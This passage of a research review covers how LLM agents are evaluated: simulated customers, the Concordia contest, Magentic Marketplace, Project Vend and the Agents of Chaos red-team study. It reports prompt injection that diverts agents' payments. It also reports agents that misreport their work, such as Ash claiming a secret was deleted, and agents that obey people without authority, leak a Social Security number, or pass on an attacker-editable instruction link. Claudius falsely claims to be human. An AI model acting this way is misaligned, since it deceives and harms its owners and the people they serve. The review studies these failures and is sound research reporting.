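Here M is how often the simulated users did something and H is how often people did it. If people expressed frustration in 20% of conversations and a simulator did so in 5%, the similarity would be 40. Zhou and colleagues then averaged four measures of behaviour with one of task outcomes and one of how users rated the agent. To see how high a score is realistic, they also compared separate groups of people with one another. The best simulator overall was DeepSeek-V3.1:

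| | People compared with other people | Best simulator compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Style of communication | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information given per turn | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Asking for clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to the agent's errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Task outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Average | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Communication style, including politeness and length, accounts for about 7 points of the 16.7-point gap between the averages, while task outcomes account for only 0.6. A developer who wants to know how often an agent succeeds may therefore be misled less than the averages suggest, but one who wants to know whether customers liked the agent would be misled more. GPT-5.1, for instance, overrated the agent's human-likeness by 55% of the scale.

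Zhou and colleagues still found that simulated users made the tasks easier. They were too cooperative, gave complete information at the start, and, when the agent made a mistake, quietly changed course instead of objecting. Poor general ability cannot fully explain this. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, except among OpenAI's GPT models, and four models that developers had trained specifically to simulate users or behave like people scored no higher than 67.2.

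Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found errors in both directions. They first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from none to five, and had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer with the same agent. The average success rate on these tasks was therefore 50% with simulated customers, compared with 45.2% with American participants.

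The overall difference is small, but the differences for some groups of tasks are larger. The agent succeeded with Americans in 30.8% of attempts at tasks where it had failed all five times with the simulated customer, but in only 39.0% of attempts at tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five. Part of the first difference may be chance, because an agent that completes a task 30.8% of the time will fail five times in a row about 16% of the time.

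The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by White Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those by Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. Both groups had the same tasks, so task difficulty does not explain the gap. GPT-4o may have had too little training with some ways of speaking, but the experiment did not test this. GPT-4o is also now an old model.

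An agent's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If a developer changed the simulator and the agent together, the simulator's effect could be mistaken for an improvement in the agent.

*UserProxyBench* shows how this could damage training. In one example, a simulated customer gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes the step the agent was meant to practise. An agent trained with many such customers would have little reason to learn to ask. The most common failure of simulated users barely shows in the agent's reward, so a developer looking only at reward could easily miss it. However, *UserProxyBench* measures whether simulated users follow their instructions, and one that follows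 them perfectly may still not behave like a person. The two comparisons with real people concern testing, so they do not show how much an agent loses by training with simulated users.

### Mixed motives in the Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest in which the players' interests only partly agreed, whereas a customer and a service agent usually want the same thing. The contest took place in Concordia, a simulator where agents describe in words what they want to do and a program called the game master decides what happens.

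The contest used five kinds of situation. In one, friends who prefer different pubs try to meet at the same one, and a pub may turn out to be closed. In another, workers decide each day whether to strike. A strike raises everyone's wages if enough of them join, but each worker can earn more that day by going to work. The other three involved an alliance between two villages, haggling over fruit, and a reality show with games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

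The organisers tested each agent in two kinds of group. In *resident mode*, copies of the agent made up most of the group, which tested whether they could keep cooperating when a few outsiders joined. In *visitor mode*, a single copy joined a group of outsiders and had to work out how they did things. The organisers had written the outsiders' strategies, which included being stubborn and cooperating only with those who cooperate.

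All 25 teams had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They designed the *scaffold*, the program around the model that controls what the model reads, what it remembers and how its answers are used. The teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked the agents on 14 that the teams had not seen. The best agents then played one another, which is a form of cross-play.

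The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in each scenario, to 1, the highest. Only five did significantly better than a standard "rational agent" used for comparison. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or following conventions. Persuasion was also the skill that most distinguished the top agents from the standard one.

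Several participants said their agents had done markedly better on the public scenarios, so the teams may have fitted their scaffolds too closely to the situations and co-players they could practise with. Gemma also sometimes produced text unrelated to the task, which is a failure of general ability. Smith and colleagues mention both problems, but their effects cannot be separated in the contest results because every entry used the same model. Rerunning the same scaffolds with a current model would show how much of the low average was due to Gemma. It would still not be a dynamic evaluation, because the outsiders did not change their strategies between games.

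### Buying and selling in Magentic Marketplace

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, compared several models in a simulated market that they built at Microsoft. Each customer has an agent that searches for businesses, asks them questions and pays for an order. Each business has an agent that answers and makes offers. In the larger version, 100 customers looked for Mexican food or building work among 300 businesses. A customer's utility is:

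U = V × F − P

Utility is F × V − P, where V is the value to the customer of getting what they want, P is the price, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. V was twice the average price, so for a meal that costs $10 on average, V is $20. A suitable offer at $8 gives a utility of 12. An $8 meal from a restaurant without the live music the customer asked for gives −8.

When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility. The agents did worse with an ordinary keyword search, and increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced total utility by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The newer models did not handle the extra results better, though Bansal and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses,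 however many they found.

The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first of three offers 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. This preference does no harm if the offers are equally good. With 100 search results, however, an early offer is more likely to come from an unsuitable business, and Bansal and colleagues think this may explain part of the loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the newest models they tested, accepted the first offer every time in some conditions. A developer might fix this without a better model by having the scaffold hold back offers until several have arrived.

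The results on manipulation were more encouraging. Some businesses put false awards, invented reviews or warnings about competitors into their descriptions. Others used *prompt injection*, text that the model may mistake for an instruction from its developer or user. These attacks often diverted all payments by GPT-4o and two small open models, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them but was vulnerable to the strongest injections.

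Bansal and colleagues call their markets static because neither side learned from earlier sales. In a real market, businesses would soon notice that the first offer usually wins, and the researchers expect them to invest in faster replies instead of better food or lower prices. Customers could then lose more than they did in the simulation, and the losses would last until developers changed the agents.

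### A shop with real customers

The customers in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) were people, and they could learn. In the first phase, which lasted about a month according to VentureBeat, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's blog post of the same title, were to stock popular products, make a profit and avoid going bankrupt. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers through the company's chat system.

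Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but it lost money. Employees talked it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. It also once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius", but thought that most of the failures had clear remedies, either a better setup for the shop or more capable models.

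Anthropic published the results of a second phase in December 2025. The Decoder reports that the shop, now using Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and new tools, made a profit and had opened in New York and London. People could still manipulate the agent, and it continued to make legal errors. The Decoder adds that such agents tend to be too friendly without strict guidelines.

The second phase changed the models, the tools and the locations together, so the profit does not show how much the newer models contributed. The remaining vulnerability to manipulation looks more like a result of training than a lack of intelligence. A model that learns to please a user in conversation has little practice with customers who gain at the shop's expense. Fixed weights may have made this worse, since an employee who found an argument that worked could use it again the next day, although Claudius could have kept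 a note of each bad sale to help guard against this.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) asked twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to make six language-model agents fail. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, an email account, its own virtual computer and access to Discord, a chat service it shared with people and sometimes with other agents. It kept its memory and operating instructions in files it could edit.

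In one case, an agent called Ash tried to protect a secret for someone who was not its owner. It had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email program and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still recoverable. In another case, Ash published researchers' names without their consent, and one researcher kept rejecting its attempts to make amends. Ash offered more each time, until it agreed to delete parts of its memory and leave the server. Shapira and colleagues suspect that training made the model too responsive to people's distress.

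They trace many of these failures to the agents' inability to keep track of whom they served. The agents tended to satisfy whoever had written to them most recently or most urgently, even if that person had no authority over them. Training with one user at a time could explain this, but the agents also often failed to work out who could read a message, which suggests that their abilities were limited too. Ash, for example, said it would reply only by email while posting in a public channel.

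One agent could spread a problem to another. A researcher persuaded an agent to store a link to a "constitution", a document that the researcher could edit later. The agent then sent the link to a second agent without being asked. The weights stayed fixed, but the researcher could now change both agents' instructions by editing the document.

The same kind of exchange also helped. Two agents called Doug and Mira, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, received the same request to move a file, which Doug refused and Mira carried out. When they later shared summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the requests looked like an attempt to explore their computers, and Mira agreed to stop complying. But agreement between agents is not always a safeguard. When someone wrote to both claiming that their owner's Discord account had been stolen, they checked by asking that same account.

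These cases show that the failures can happen, but not how often. They also don't show whether Claude or Kimi was safer, because the agents did not all face the same requests. Shapira and colleagues expect better engineering to fix some of the problems, such as missing tools, but regard prompt injection as structural. A language model receives instructions and other people's text as tokens in the same context, and cannot reliably distinguish which of them carry authority.

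Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted attacks in Magentic Marketplace, but Bansal and colleagues had written those attacks in advance, whereas Shapira's researchers could try something else after each refusal. One agent refused to reveal a Social Security number when a researcher asked for it directly, then disclosed it by forwarding the whole email thread. Newer models may reject most of the attacks in a fixed test and still fail against people who have time to look for one that works, much as KataGo beat ordinary opponents and lost to one that had practised against it.
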